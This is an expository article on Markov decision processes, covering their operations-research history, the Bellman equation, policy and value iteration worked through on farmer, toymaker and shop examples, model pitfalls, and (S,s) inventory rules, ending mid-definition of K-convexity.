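# Markov decision processes: from planning tool for managers to model of an agent

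## Managers, analysts and Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, a decision-maker observes the state of a system and picks one of the available options. The choice earns or costs money and also changes the odds of the system's next state, so the option that earns the most today may be a poor one over a year. Mathematicians, economists and engineers developed the model in the 1940s and 1950s, mostly for military and industrial clients who had stocks, reservoirs or weapons to manage. It became a standard tool of operations research, the discipline that applies scientific method to running organizations. Computer scientists later built on it to develop reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a program improves its choices using the rewards that follow its actions. Feinberg and Shwartz's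 *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on the subject, lists other names for the theory, including sequential stochastic optimization and stochastic dynamic programming.

### The parts of the model

A farmer with one field is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Every spring she tests the soil, finds it rich or poor, and either plants a crop or lets the field rest for a year. Planting earns money and wears the soil out. Resting earns nothing and tends to restore it. Suppose these figures, with money in thousands of dollars:

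| Soil this spring | Action | Reward this year | Chance of rich soil next spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| rich | plant | 10 | 0.5 |
| rich | rest | 0 | 1 |
| poor | plant | 4 | 0 |
| poor | rest | 0 | 0.75 |

The *state* is what the farmer must know about the present situation to choose well, here whether the soil is rich or poor. An *action* is an option available in a state. The *reward* is the number attached to a step, here the year's earnings. The *transition probabilities* are the chances of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. For example, a rich field under crop stays rich or turns poor with probability 0.5 each. In the usual notation, $x$ is the state, $A(x)$ is the set of actions available in it, $r(x,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ there, and $p(y\mid x,a)$ is the probability that state $y$ comes next.

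Markov decision processes are named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov. They assume that transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include any history that affects those probabilities. If soil recovers more slowly after ten years of cropping than after two, for example, the state has to include the number of years under crop as well as whether the soil is rich or poor.

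A *policy* is a rule that names an action for every state. There are four policies for the field. Two of them leave rich land idle forever, so the choice is between planting every year and rotation, which means planting when the soil is rich and resting it when poor. Feinberg and Shwartz also allow policies that depend on the date, on the whole history or on a random draw, but with finitely many states and actions and no end date, none of these can do better than the best fixed rule.

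To compare the two policies, the farmer needs a way to add up money that arrives in different years. The *discount factor*, written $\beta$, is a number below one that multiplies a reward once for each period of delay. At 0.9, a thousand dollars next year counts as 900 now, and a thousand the year after as 810. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected total of discounted future rewards from each state. At a discount factor of 0.9, rotation is worth 63.3 starting from rich soil and 55.1 starting from poor, while planting every year is worth 50.9 and 40. At 0.5, with the soil behaving exactly as before, planting every year is better, worth 16 and 8 against 15.6 and 6.7 for rotation. The order switches at about 0.62.

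Some analysts prefer not to discount and instead compare policies by their *gain*, the long-run average reward per period. Under rotation, the field is rich in 60 percent of years over the long run, and the gain is 6. Planting every year eventually exhausts the soil, and the gain is 4.

### The Bellman equation

With two states, a person can try every policy. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, the US Air Force's research contractor in California, wanted to solve problems with too many policies to try. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, starts from the obvious method, which is to list every possible course of action, compute the return from each and keep the best. Over ten years, the field already has $2^{20}$ possible year-by-year rules, more than a million. Bellman observed that this method produces far more information than anyone needs, because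 to act well now a person only needs to know the right decision for the present state. He expressed this idea as the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state to which it led.

So the calculation can start with the last year and work backwards. In her last year on the land, the farmer plants whatever the soil, earning 10 if it is good and 4 if it is poor. With two years left and poor soil, planting earns 4 now and 4 next year, for a total of 8. Resting the field earns nothing now but an average of $0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 4 = 8.5$ next year (ignoring the discount factor over so short a period), so she rests it. A ten-year plan takes twenty such comparisons, one for each soil condition in each year.

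If there is no last year, the backward calculation has nowhere to start, and the value of a state has to satisfy an equation in which it appears on both sides:

$$V(x)=\max_{a\in A(x)}\Big[\,r(x,a)+\beta\sum_{y}p(y\mid x,a)\,V(y)\Big]$$

This is the Bellman equation, or optimality equation. The value of a state under the best policy is the maximum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. The best policy chooses an action that reaches this maximum in each state. For poor soil at a discount factor of 0.9, resting gives $0.9\,(0.75 \times 63.3 + 0.25 \times 55.1)$, about 55.1, and planting gives $4 + 0.9 \times 55.1$, about 53.6, so rotation satisfies the equation there. It also satisfies the equation for rich soil.

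The gain has an equation of its own. Where the best long-run average is the same from every starting state, Feinberg and Shwartz give it in a form equivalent to

$$g+h(x)=\max_{a\in A(x)}\Big[\,r(x,a)+\sum_{y}p(y\mid x,a)\,h(y)\Big]$$

Here $g$ is the best gain and $h(x)$ measures the advantage of starting in state $x$. For the field, $g$ is 6 and a rich field is worth 8 more than a poor one. The farmer gives up a sure 4 to rest poor soil because a 0.75 chance of gaining 8 is worth 6.

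### Executives decide, analysts advise

The farmer owns the field, chooses what to count as reward, works out the rule and drives the tractor. The organizations for which analysts first built such models divided these roles among different people, a practice that came out of the Second World War.

Philip Morse, a physicist, and George Kimball, a chemist, had both served in the US Navy's Operations Research Group. Their textbook, *Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951), was first a classified document. Its opening sentence defines operations research as "a scientific method of providing executive departments with a quantitative basis for decisions" about the operations under their control. The definition was widely used. A committee of the US National Research Council, which included Morse, reported nearly the same wording from Charles Kittel of the Bell Telephone Laboratories,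 and much the same idea from Charles Goodeve of the British Iron and Steel Research Association, who also called the work "quantitative common sense".

Morse and Kimball took "basis" to mean that the numbers were only part of the matter. Politics, morale and tradition also affect most decisions, and it was the executive's right and responsibility to take them into account. The analyst should present the quantitative side clearly and perhaps point out what it omits, but "does not and should not make the decision". They wanted the two roles kept separate because the pressure to reach a decision makes it harder to look at an operation impersonally, and in their experience an analyst who moved into an executive post lost much of his usefulness as an analyst. They also wanted analysts to report directly to the officer who decides, and held that no project was complete until that officer had the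 findings in a form that helped him.

One of their examples is a field kitchen where soldiers queued to clean their mess kits in four tubs, two for washing and two for rinsing. An analyst noticed that washing took three times as long as rinsing and suggested three tubs for washing and one for rinsing. The change raised the theoretical flow by half, and on most days no line formed at all. Morse and Kimball add that soldiers in the queue may well have had the same idea but had no access to anyone who could act on it.

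Mood (1953), a reviewer from RAND, was unconvinced. In *The Analysts' Bookshelf*, he jokingly retold the story from the mess sergeant's side. With everyone rinsing in one tub, the bacteria count shot up and a third of the outfit fell ill. Once the analyst had left, the sergeant switched to three rinse tubs, and the long line that resulted strengthened the men's legs so much that they later managed a thirty-mile march. Mood's serious objection was that the analysts had counted waiting time but not health. He made a similar objection to the book's study of anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships, which did not estimate how often ships came under attack or compare the cost of the guns with the losses they prevented. He argued that many of the considerations Morse and Kimball left to the executive could be roughly quantified. He also disputed their reading of "basis". To him, a quantitative basis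 meant that the analyst had reduced the question until the executive only had to tell two from four.

Morse and Kimball had themselves shown how much a conclusion can depend on the measure chosen. Large and small convoys lost about the same number of ships per attack, and the advantage of large convoys appeared only when the analysts measured the percentage lost of all ships crossing the ocean. They concluded that choosing the criterion solves much of a problem. In an MDP, the criterion is the reward. If the analyst chooses it, the analyst makes part of the executive's decision, and that part would grow as Mood's successors put more of the executive's concerns into numbers.

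### Rules of action

The problems behind the MDP came from clients of the kind Morse and Kimball had in mind, who wanted a decision rule. *Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization* (Klein, 2007) compares two early cases. One is that of Pierre Massé, a French hydroelectric engineer who formulated his problem in 1940 and published it in 1944. France was desperately short of coal. Each month the managers of the electricity network could release water from the dams to save coal immediately, or hold it back for a harder month, without knowing how much rain would fall or how much power people would use. Massé's rule compared the value of running a little more water through the turbines now with the expected value of keeping that water in the reservoir. The rule was to release more while the present use was worth more, and less when it was not. He computed the expected value by working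 backwards from the future. These two values are the two terms inside the brackets of the Bellman equation, which got its name more than a decade later.

In the summer of 1950 the US Office of Naval Research brought the economists Kenneth Arrow and Jacob Marschak to RAND to study military stocks. With the mathematician Theodore Harris, they studied an ordering practice already in use, under which a storekeeper waits until stock falls to a low mark and then orders enough to reach a high one. They asked where to set the two marks when demand is uncertain and both storage and shortage cost money. They had not seen Massé's work, but Klein's comparison shows that the two studies agree closely. In both, stock left over from one period carries into the next, chance affects the stock level, and the answer is a quantified instruction to whoever manages the stock.

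Bellman generalized the approach, and his client also influenced it. According to Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, the Air Force preferred solutions in the form of a policy. One of Bellman's published illustrations concerns two gold mines and a single delicate machine. In either mine, the machine digs out a fixed fraction of the remaining gold or breaks down beyond repair, each with a known probability, and the owner wants as much gold as possible before it breaks. The solution is to send the machine to the mine with the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss. Bellman warned that such a simple rule fails in more complicated processes, and credited a counterexample to Samuel Karlin and Harold Shapiro. Klein identifies the mine problem as an unclassified stand-in for one in nuclear strategy, with a bomber in place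 of the machine and damage to two targets in place of the gold. In memoir extracts printed in Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman recalled that he had never before seen an equation whose solution was easiest to state as an action. He came to think of a solution as "a rule telling the decisionmaker what to do".

Bellman's memoir is more reliable on his ideas than on dates. He wrote that he chose the name "dynamic programming" in the autumn of 1950 to hide his mathematics from a Secretary of Defense named Wilson, who loathed the word "research", but Charles Wilson did not take that office until 1953. "Programming" was already the military's ordinary word for planning. Bellman also counted Markovian decision processes among his own new theories, and in 1957 he published a paper titled *A Markovian Decision Process*. Feinberg and Shwartz also credit others.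 They note that many experts regard Lloyd Shapley's paper on stochastic games as the first study of MDPs, since a stochastic game with one player is an MDP. They date the systematic study of MDPs from the book in which Ronald Howard introduced policy iteration, a method of computing the best policy.

Howard had ties to both traditions. He earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), working with Kimball and Morse, according to Shachter and Derby's obituary tribute. Stanford University's *Engineering Good Decisions* adds that he worked closely with Kimball on projects at the consulting firm Arthur D. Little and met Bellman at MIT.

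The executive in the 1951 textbook made decisions one at a time, such as whether to enlarge the convoys or change the setting of a depth charge, weighing the analyst's figures along with other considerations. A policy specifies an action for every state in advance, so an executive who adopts one decides once, and a clerk or a machine can then look up each action. In Feinberg and Shwartz's formal definition, "a decision-maker" selects an action at each step. The mathematics requires nothing more, so the term could refer to the executive who holds the authority, the analyst who chose the states and rewards, the calculation that picked out the best action, or the person who carries it out.

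## Howard's method: building the model and solving it before anyone acts

Howard came to the Markov decision process in the 1950s through a consulting job for Sears, Roebuck and Company, the American mail-order and department-store business. The job was to work out how Sears could mail its catalogs most profitably. This account is Howard's own, from Howard (2002), *Comments on the Origin and Application of Markov Decision Processes*, first published in 1978. Howard did the analysis and left the decision to Sears, dividing the work as Morse and Kimball had recommended.

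### The Sears catalog study

The analyst first builds the model. Howard sorted customers into about 50 states. Once a season, each customer either moved to a new state or stayed in the same one. The reward for a transition was the marginal profit less the cost of the catalogs mailed. He also needed the transition probabilities, and with 50 states there are up to 2,500 of them for each mailing choice.

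Sears already had an Addressograph system, which printed customers' addresses from plates. Special runs of the system gave the transition probabilities, and Howard thought his approach would have been infeasible without it. In a 2002 afterword, he remarked that a modern database could instantly produce the numbers he had laboriously taken from the plates.

The analyst also chooses the length of the step. A season suits a business that mails by the season, but many systems change at irregular times. In a 1964 paper for the Operations Research Society of Japan, Howard described how practical cases had forced him to extend the model. One extension lets the time spent in a state vary at random, with probabilities that depend on the present state and the next one.

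Some invented figures show why mailing catalogs is a problem of this kind. Suppose a catalog costs a dollar, and sending one to a lapsed customer brings in an average of 60 cents this season before that cost, so the mailing loses 40 cents this season. Suppose it also raises the chance that the customer is active next season by five percentage points, and that an active customer is worth 12 dollars more than a lapsed one over the following years. That adds 60 cents on average, which more than covers the loss, so Sears should send the catalog.

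Howard computed the best policy for both discounted profit and average profit per season, using value iteration, a method that improves its estimate of each state's value round by round. The runs took a long time on vacuum-tube computers but were worth their cost. The best policy differed from the one Sears had been using. It also differed from maximizing each season's profit, because it took into account the effect on customers' future states. The model predicted that the best policy would make the catalog operation a few percent more profitable, which came to several million dollars a year.

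Sears first tried the policy on what Howard called the test index, a selected set of customers whose purchases it monitored carefully, and the results confirmed the policy. It later applied the policy to all its customers, and Howard recalled that the results closely matched the model's predictions.

This is probably a better test than most models of the time had, but the only evidence for it is Howard's memory. He gave no figures for either check and did not say whether a comparable group of customers stayed on the old policy during the same seasons. Without such a group, the effect of a good year for retailing could be mistaken for the effect of the new policy. When asked in 1978 whether the data were available, he said they were probably buried in the archives of Sears and the consulting firm Arthur D. Little.

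The slow computer runs made Howard suspect that there might be a way to go directly to the best policy, and after about six months' work under Kimball's supervision he had policy iteration. Bellman had published on "iteration in policy space" by 1957. Howard said that he had not known of it, since he was already writing his thesis that year, but that Kimball might have known and influenced him indirectly. Howard called Kimball his adviser, but MIT's catalog entry for the thesis, Howard (1958), *Studies in discrete dynamic programming*, lists Morse.

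### The toymaker

The thesis grew into a short book, Howard (1960), *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*. The book does not mention Sears because the work for the company was proprietary. Howard used invented examples instead, including a toymaker, a taxi driver, a baseball team and a car owner. The statistician Barry Brown recommended them as "interesting and occasionally amusing" in *On the Iterative Method of Dynamic Programming on a Finite Space Discrete Time Markov Process*, published in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics*. Howard later wondered whether the book would have led to more practical use, which he thought remained rare, if he had been able to present the original application.

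At any time, the toymaker's product is either successful or unsuccessful. If it is successful, he can do nothing or pay for advertising, which makes it more likely to stay successful. If it is unsuccessful, he can do nothing or pay for research, which makes success more likely next period.

| Toy now | Action | Expected reward this period | Chance of a successful toy next period |
|---|---|---|---|
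| successful | do nothing | 6 | 0.5 |
| successful | advertise | 4 | 0.8 |
| unsuccessful | do nothing | −3 | 0.4 |
| unsuccessful | research | −5 | 0.7 |

A course exercise about a manufacturer uses the same figures, and MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) has published its solution. In both states, doing nothing earns 2 more this period than the alternative.

Policy iteration starts with any policy, evaluates it, and uses the result to look for a better one. Here the starting policy is never to spend anything. Evaluating it gives the gain $g$ and, for each state $x$, the relative value $h(x)$, which is the advantage of starting there.

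Lecture notes from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic derive the equations for these quantities. Over a long run of $n$ periods, the expected total from state $x$ is close to $ng+h(x)$, because each extra period adds the gain and the starting state adds a constant. The same total also equals this period's reward plus the expected total over the remaining $n-1$ periods. Setting the two expressions equal makes $n$ cancel, and for each state this leaves

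$$g+h(x)=r(x,a)+\sum_y p(y\mid x,a)\,h(y)$$

This is the gain equation from the farmer's field without the maximum, because the policy has already fixed the action $a$. There is one equation for each state, and one more unknown than equations. Only the differences between relative values affect the choice of action, so Howard set one relative value to zero.

Set the relative value of an unsuccessful toy to zero and write $h$ for that of a successful one. For the policy of doing nothing, the equations are

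$$g+h=6+0.5h,\qquad g=-3+0.4h$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $h=9+0.1h$, so $h$ is 10 and $g$ is 1. The toymaker earns an average of 1 per period, and having a successful toy is worth 10 more to him than having an unsuccessful one.

The next step is to check, in each state, whether another action would do better given that a successful toy is worth 10. For a successful toy, doing nothing scores $6+0.5\times 10=11$ and advertising scores $4+0.8\times 10=12$. For an unsuccessful toy, doing nothing scores $-3+0.4\times 10=1$ and research scores $-5+0.7\times 10=2$. The new policy is therefore to advertise when the toy is successful and do research when it is unsuccessful.

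In the second round, the equations for the new policy are

$$g+h=4+0.8h,\qquad g=-5+0.7h$$

Here $h$ is 10 again and $g$ is 2. Since the relative value has not changed, the four scores are also the same. The new policy already picks the higher score in each state, so the procedure stops. The gain has risen from 1 to 2 in two rounds.

The toymaker now earns 2 less with a successful toy and 2 less with an unsuccessful one, but he earns more on average because his toy is successful more often. If he never spends, his toy is successful in 4 periods out of 9, and the average is $\tfrac49\times 6-\tfrac59\times 3=1$. If he advertises and does research, it is successful in 7 periods out of 9, and the average is $\tfrac79\times 4-\tfrac29\times 5=2$. MIT OpenCourseWare also gives averages for the two policies in between, which are 5/3 for advertising without research and 17/12 for research without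 advertising.

### Why the procedure stops at the best policy

The toymaker had only four policies and could have compared them all. If Howard's only choice for each Sears customer had been whether to mail a catalog, 50 states would have allowed $2^{50}$ policies, more than a thousand trillion. Policy iteration evaluates only a few of them, so it needs a guarantee that it will not cycle or stop before finding the best policy.

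The argument is simplest with a discount factor. Suppose that in some states an action has a better score than the old policy's. The toymaker then gains by using the new action for one period and going back to the old policy. He faces the same comparison in the next period, so using the new actions for two periods before going back is at least as good as using them for one. The same reasoning applies to each further period, so following the new policy forever is at least as good as following the old one from every state, and strictly better from some.

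Because every round produces a strictly better policy, no policy can come up twice. A model with finitely many states and actions has finitely many policies, so the rounds must end. They end when no action in any state scores higher than the one already in use. The policy's values then satisfy the Bellman equation, which means the policy is optimal.

Average reward is harder than discounted reward. The gain may stay the same from one round to the next while only the relative values improve, and if some states cannot lead to others, the best gain can depend on where the process starts. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), the statistician David Blackwell credited Howard with solving the discounted problem and called the undiscounted case "substantially more difficult". He treated it as the limit of discounted problems as the discount factor approaches one, and got slightly further than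 Howard, though he considered his results incomplete.

### Value iteration and linear programming

Howard solves the toymaker's problem by value iteration before introducing policy iteration. Value iteration repeats Bellman's backward calculation until the answers converge.

| Periods left | Best total from a successful toy | Best total from an unsuccessful toy | Best actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −3 | do nothing in either state |
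| 2 | 8.2 | −1.7 | advertise, research |
| 3 | 10.22 | 0.23 | advertise, research |
| 4 | 12.22 | 2.22 | advertise, research |

With one period left, the toymaker spends nothing because no later period would benefit. With two or more left, he spends in both states. With each added period, the totals grow by amounts that approach 2, the gain, and the difference between the two columns approaches 10, the relative value. Value iteration therefore approaches the numbers that policy iteration reached exactly in its second round.

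With a discount factor, value iteration is guaranteed to approach the true values at a minimum rate. QuantEcon, a project that publishes lectures and code for economists, explains that the updating rule is a contraction mapping. This means that each time the rule is applied to two different sets of guesses, the largest gap between them is multiplied by the discount factor or less. Any starting guess therefore converges to the true values. At a discount factor of 0.9, the toymaker's true values are about 22.2 for a successful toy and 12.3 for an unsuccessful one. Starting from zero, value iteration takes about seventy rounds to come within a hundredth of them, although the best actions stop changing in the second round. An analyst who stops early needs the guarantee to know how far the current policy could fall short of the best one.

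Each round of policy iteration takes more work than a round of value iteration, because it solves a system with one equation for each state. For the Sears model that meant 50 equations with 50 unknowns, which take roughly 40,000 multiplications to solve. A round of value iteration on the same model with two mailing choices takes about 5,000. But policy iteration usually finishes in a few rounds. If the discount factor were 0.97 a season, value iteration would need more than 200 rounds, or over a million multiplications, to shrink its initial error a thousandfold. For a model with thousands of states, value iteration can take less work overall, since the work of solving the equations grows with the cube of the number of states.

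The economist Alan Manne published another method in 1960. He showed that an analyst could hand the whole problem to a linear program, a standard calculation that finds the best value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. Manne's unknowns are the long-run fractions of periods in which each pair of state and action occurs. For the toymaker there are four fractions. Let $a$ be the share of periods in which he has a successful toy and does nothing, and $b$ the share in which he has one and advertises. Let $c$ be the share in which he has an unsuccessful toy and does nothing, and $d$ the share in which he has one and does research. The program is to maximize

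$$6a+4b-3c-5d$$

subject to

$$a+b+c+d=1,\qquad a+b=0.5a+0.8b+0.4c+0.7d$$

with none of the fractions below zero. The first constraint makes the fractions add up to one. The second requires the share of periods with a successful toy to equal the share of periods that lead to one, as it must in the long run. The solution is $b=7/9$ and $d=2/9$, with a gain of 2, and the pairs with a fraction above zero form the best policy.

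MIT OpenCourseWare gives the discounted version, where the unknowns are the values of the two states. The solution is the smallest pair of values such that each state's value is at least as large as the score of every action in that state. At a discount factor of 0.9, these values are 22.20 and 12.31, the same as policy iteration finds. The constraints for advertising and research hold with equality, while in those for doing nothing the state's value is larger than the action's score.

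A linear program can easily include limits that don't fit into the Bellman equation. Suppose the toymaker's bank allows him to do research in at most one period in ten. With $d\le 0.1$ added to Manne's program, he should still advertise after every success, but after a failure he should do research only about 35 percent of the time, at random. His gain falls to about 1.82. The best fixed rule that meets the limit, advertising without research, earns 1.67. The general result that no policy can beat the best fixed rule therefore doesn't hold under a limit of this kind.

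All three methods are still taught. A Leiden University course on Markov decision theory covers policy iteration, linear programming and value iteration, the last under the name successive approximation.

### Testing the answer against the discount factor

As with the farmer's field, the toymaker's best policy depends on the discount factor, and an analyst can calculate where it switches. At a discount factor $\beta$, the difference in value between a successful and an unsuccessful toy is $9/(1-0.1\beta)$, both under the policy of never spending and under the policy of always spending. Advertising costs 2 now and raises the chance of a success next period by 0.3, and the same is true of research. Spending is worthwhile when

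$$0.3\,\beta\,\frac{9}{1-0.1\beta}>2$$

which holds when $\beta$ is above $20/29$, or about 0.69. Below that, the toymaker should never spend anything, and above it he should advertise and do research. The two decisions switch at the same point because they have the same cost and the same effect on the odds. MIT OpenCourseWare calls the first policy shortsighted and the second farsighted.

A discount factor of 0.69 means that the toymaker would demand a return of 45 percent per period. If a period is a year, few owners demand that much, so he can accept the recommendation without deciding whether his money should earn 5 percent or 10. But the shortsighted policy may be right if he expects to sell the business next year or if the bank is about to call in its loan. The analyst can calculate the discount factor at which the best policy changes, but only the toymaker knows whether his own is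 higher or lower.

The discounted and average-reward criteria are closely related when the discount factor $\beta$ is near one. According to lecture notes from Stanford University, the discounted value of a state is then approximately $g/(1-\beta)$ plus a constant for that state. For the toymaker's best policy at a discount factor of 0.9, the first term is $2/0.1=20$. The constants, which are relative values scaled to average zero over the long run, are 2.22 for a successful toy and −7.78 for an unsuccessful one. The approximation gives 22.22 and 12.22, while the true values are 22.20 and 12.31. A firm that plans far enough ahead will therefore usually choose the same policy under either criterion.

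### What comes out of the computer

The result is a table with one line for each state. The toymaker's table has two lines: advertise if the toy is successful, and do research if it is unsuccessful. The Sears table had about fifty. Somebody still had to look up each customer, pull the right address plates and post the catalogs.

Howard's baseball example divides the work in the same way. *Baseball Model*, on the teaching website Operations Research Models and Methods, describes a model of a single inning. The states record the number of outs and which bases have runners, which makes 24 combinations before the inning ends. The actions are a coach's instructions to the batter and runners. Before the game, the analyst computes a table of the best instruction for each state. During the game, the coach looks up the instruction for the current state, and the players try to carry it out.

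Howard's program takes no actions and receives no information about the results of anyone else's. It needs every number at the start and finishes its work before the first catalog is mailed, whereas a program that learns by trial and error can do without the transition probabilities and get its information by playing. Howard's program computes the best policy for the model it is given, and the resulting table looks just as authoritative if the model is wrong. People have to find the mistakes, and some kinds are much easier to find than others.

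### A state that leaves something out

An analyst who defines the states too coarsely groups together situations that develop differently. Suppose research rescues the toymaker's new flops with probability 0.9, but rescues toys that have already failed for a period or more with probability only 0.5. If his records contain as many new flops as old ones, the analyst will correctly report the average, 0.7.

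The figure is correct for the past, when the toymaker did research only now and then and let flops get old. Once he follows the table and does research after every failure, five out of six flops are new over the long run, and research rescues 83 percent of all flops. His gain settles at about 2.26, while the model predicted 2. Here the error is in his favor. With other figures, the change of policy would increase the share of cases that research rescues least often, and he would earn less than the model predicted.

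The analyst can find the mistake by splitting the records according to what happened earlier and comparing the groups. If the state is adequate, the chance of a success next period should be the same for a toy that failed last period as for one that has failed five periods in a row. The same check works for the baseball model, where a state made of outs and bases leaves out who is at bat. A coach with a strong hitter coming up would want to know about that omission before he follows the table.

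### Probabilities that are badly estimated

Even with the right states, the analyst has to estimate the probabilities from records, and there may be few of them. Suppose the toymaker did research after twenty failures, and fourteen successes followed. The estimated success rate is 0.7, but with only twenty cases the standard error is about 0.1, so the true rate could easily be below four in seven, or about 57 percent. If it is, the toymaker should advertise his successes and do no research.

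If it is 0.5, the recommended policy earns 1.43 per period, while advertising without research would earn 1.67. The toymaker can notice the error because he earns much less than the 2 the model predicted. A monitored group like the one Sears used can expose such an error while only some customers are on the new policy. A hundred past cases would have cut the standard error to about 0.05 and made the mistake much less likely.

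The solver makes estimation errors worse because it picks the actions with the highest scores. It is more likely to choose an action whose chances the analyst has overestimated than one whose chances he has underestimated. So the forecast for the chosen policy tends to be too high even if the individual estimates are right on average. The effect is small with two actions in each state, but it can be large with many actions and few records for each.

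Records also cover only actions that people have taken. If Sears had never mailed a catalog to a certain kind of lapsed customer, Howard could not have learned from its plates what would happen if it did. The analyst then has to guess, leave the action out or ask the client to try it on a few customers.

### A reward that leaves out a cost

The toymaker's analyst counted the money spent on advertising and research, but suppose he left out the evenings and weekends that the toymaker himself puts into every campaign and research project. If the toymaker values that time at 1.2 for each period in which he advertises or does research, the recommended policy is worth 0.8 per period, less than the 1 he would get by doing neither. The recommended action is then wrong in both states.

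A test group would not reveal this omission, because the test measures success with the same incomplete reward. The states and probabilities are accurate, and the money comes in at 2 per period as predicted. By monitoring what customers bought, Sears could detect a wrong forecast of purchases, but not a cost that nobody charged to the catalog operation. That cost would show up in another department's budget or in complaints from the people who bear it. Mood's joke about the sick soldiers concerned the same mistake. The remedy is for the analyst to go through the reward line by line with the people who will live with the policy before he runs the computer, and to ask them again once they are using it.

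### Too many states

An analyst who adds detail to fix these problems soon has more states than he can handle, because each new feature multiplies their number. If Howard had added a customer's region, with ten possibilities, and age group, with another ten, his 50 states would have become 5,000, and the table of transition probabilities for each mailing choice would have grown from 2,500 entries to 25 million. A warehouse with twenty products and ten possible stock levels for each has $10^{20}$ states, too many for any computer to list an action for each, let alone compute the best policy.

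Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. The principle of optimality avoids checking every sequence of decisions, but the calculation still has to cover every state. For a warehouse like this one, a computer that can handle ten times as many states can handle only one more product.

This failure is the easiest to notice because the calculation runs out of memory or never finishes, so nobody can act on a bad table. People usually respond by merging states until the model fits, but that can hide differences that matter, such as the one between new and old flops. Splitting states avoids that problem but leaves fewer records for each state. If Howard had gone from 50 states to 5,000, he would have had a hundredth as many customers per state to estimate each set of probabilities from.

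## Deciding when and how much to reorder

Stock control is among the earliest and most widely studied uses of Markov decision processes, according to Puterman and Chan's textbook chapter *Examples and Applications* (2021). A manager checks the stock every day or week and orders more before she knows how much customers will want. If she orders too little, she loses sales, and if she orders too much, she ties up money and pays for storage. The model is small for a single product, but a single model of a warehouse with twenty products is too large to solve.

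The state is the stock on hand plus anything already on order. The action is the quantity to order now. Next week's stock is this week's stock plus the delivery, minus what customers buy, which is random. The reward is revenue minus the costs of ordering, holding stock and running short. An order usually has a fixed cost, such as paperwork or a truck, plus a price for each unit.

The state should include goods on order because an empty shelf with a truck due tomorrow calls for a different decision from an empty shelf with nothing on the way. If customers wait for late goods, the analyst can let the stock go below zero, as Puterman and Chan do, so that a state of −3 means the shop owes three units. If the delivery time is also fixed, the manager needs to know only the sum of stock on hand and stock on order. If customers go elsewhere instead, she needs to know how much is due on each coming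 date. With ten possible quantities due in each of the next four weeks, there are 10,000 combinations for every level of stock on the shelf.

### A shop with room for two units

Suppose a shop can hold two units of a product. Each week, customers ask for no units with probability 0.25, one with probability 0.5 and two with probability 0.25. A delivery costs 4 regardless of its size and arrives immediately. Each unit left over at the end of the week costs 1, and each lost sale costs 8, including the lost profit.

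| Units on the shelf after any delivery | Expected cost of leftovers | Expected cost of lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

The manager could top up the shelf to two units every week, or wait until it is empty and then order two. If she waits, the shop will begin 45 percent of weeks with no stock, 40 percent with one unit and 15 percent with two. If she tops up, she pays for a delivery after every week with a sale, which is three weeks in four.

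| Average cost per week | Order two when empty | Top up every week |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1.80 | 3.00 |
| Leftovers | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Lost sales | 0.80 | 0 |
| Total | 3.30 | 4.00 |

Waiting is cheaper by 0.70 a week, and Howard's improvement step confirms it. When one unit is left, a second unit would save 1.25 this week and 1.35 on average in later weeks, a total of 2.60, which is less than the delivery charge of 4. The shop has only six fixed policies, and the other four each cost at least 5 a week.

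The answer depends on the delivery charge. If a delivery cost less than about 1.67, topping up every week would be cheaper.

### The rule with two marks

Ordering two units when the shelf is empty is an example of an $(S,s)$ rule, in which the manager orders enough to bring the stock up to $S$ whenever it falls to $s$ or below. Here $s$ is 0 and $S$ is 2. Topping up every week is also an $(S,s)$ rule, with $s$ equal to 1 and $S$ equal to 2.

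Arrow, Harris and Marschak studied this storekeeper's practice. Klein reports that the US military was already using a two-bin version, in which a storekeeper draws parts from one bin, reorders when it is empty, and uses the second until the delivery comes. Half a century later, in *The genesis of 'optimal inventory policy'* (2002), Arrow called the origins of their paper "rather simple" and said that his records from the period seemed not to exist.

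The three published their analysis as *Optimal Inventory Policy* in 1951. They began with constant demand that the manager knows in advance. In the simplest such case, she has no reason to order before the shelf is empty, and she only has to decide how many units to order at once to spread the delivery charge. They then let demand vary at random, first in a static model and then in a dynamic one where unused stock carries over. For both models, they worked out the best maximum stock and the best reordering point, which depend on the probability of each level of demand, the cost of ordering and the penalty for running short.

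Herbert Scarf, a mathematician who later turned to economics, proved in *The Optimality of (S, s) Policies in the Dynamic Inventory Problem* (1960) that no other kind of rule does better than the best rule with two marks when every order carries the same fixed charge and each unit costs the same. Finding the best pair of marks does not prove this, because the search leaves out other kinds of rules, such as ordering at a stock of 3, waiting at 5, and ordering again at 7.

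### What the fixed charge does in Scarf's proof

Without a fixed charge, the two marks $s$ and $S$ would coincide. If holding and shortage costs rise in the ordinary way, the expected cost of having $y$ units on the shelf is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of $y$. A manager whose stock is below the level that minimizes this cost should order up to that level, even if she is only one unit short. With a fixed charge, she should tolerate a small shortfall, so $s$ is below $S$.

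The charge also makes the problem harder, because the cost curve loses the convex (bowl) shape that the simple argument relies on. In the shop, starting a week with one unit instead of none saves 1.40 in the long run, and starting with two instead of one saves a further 2.60. On a convex cost curve, the second unit could never save more than the first. Here it does because an empty shop pays for one delivery that brings both units, and starting with two units avoids that delivery, while starting with one only postpones it.

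Scarf's solution was a weaker property called K-convexity, where $K$ is the fixed charge. A function $f$ is K-convex if, for every $x$ and all positive $a$ and $b$,

$$K+f(x+a)\;\ge\; f(x)+a\,\frac{f(x)-f(x-b)}{b}$$

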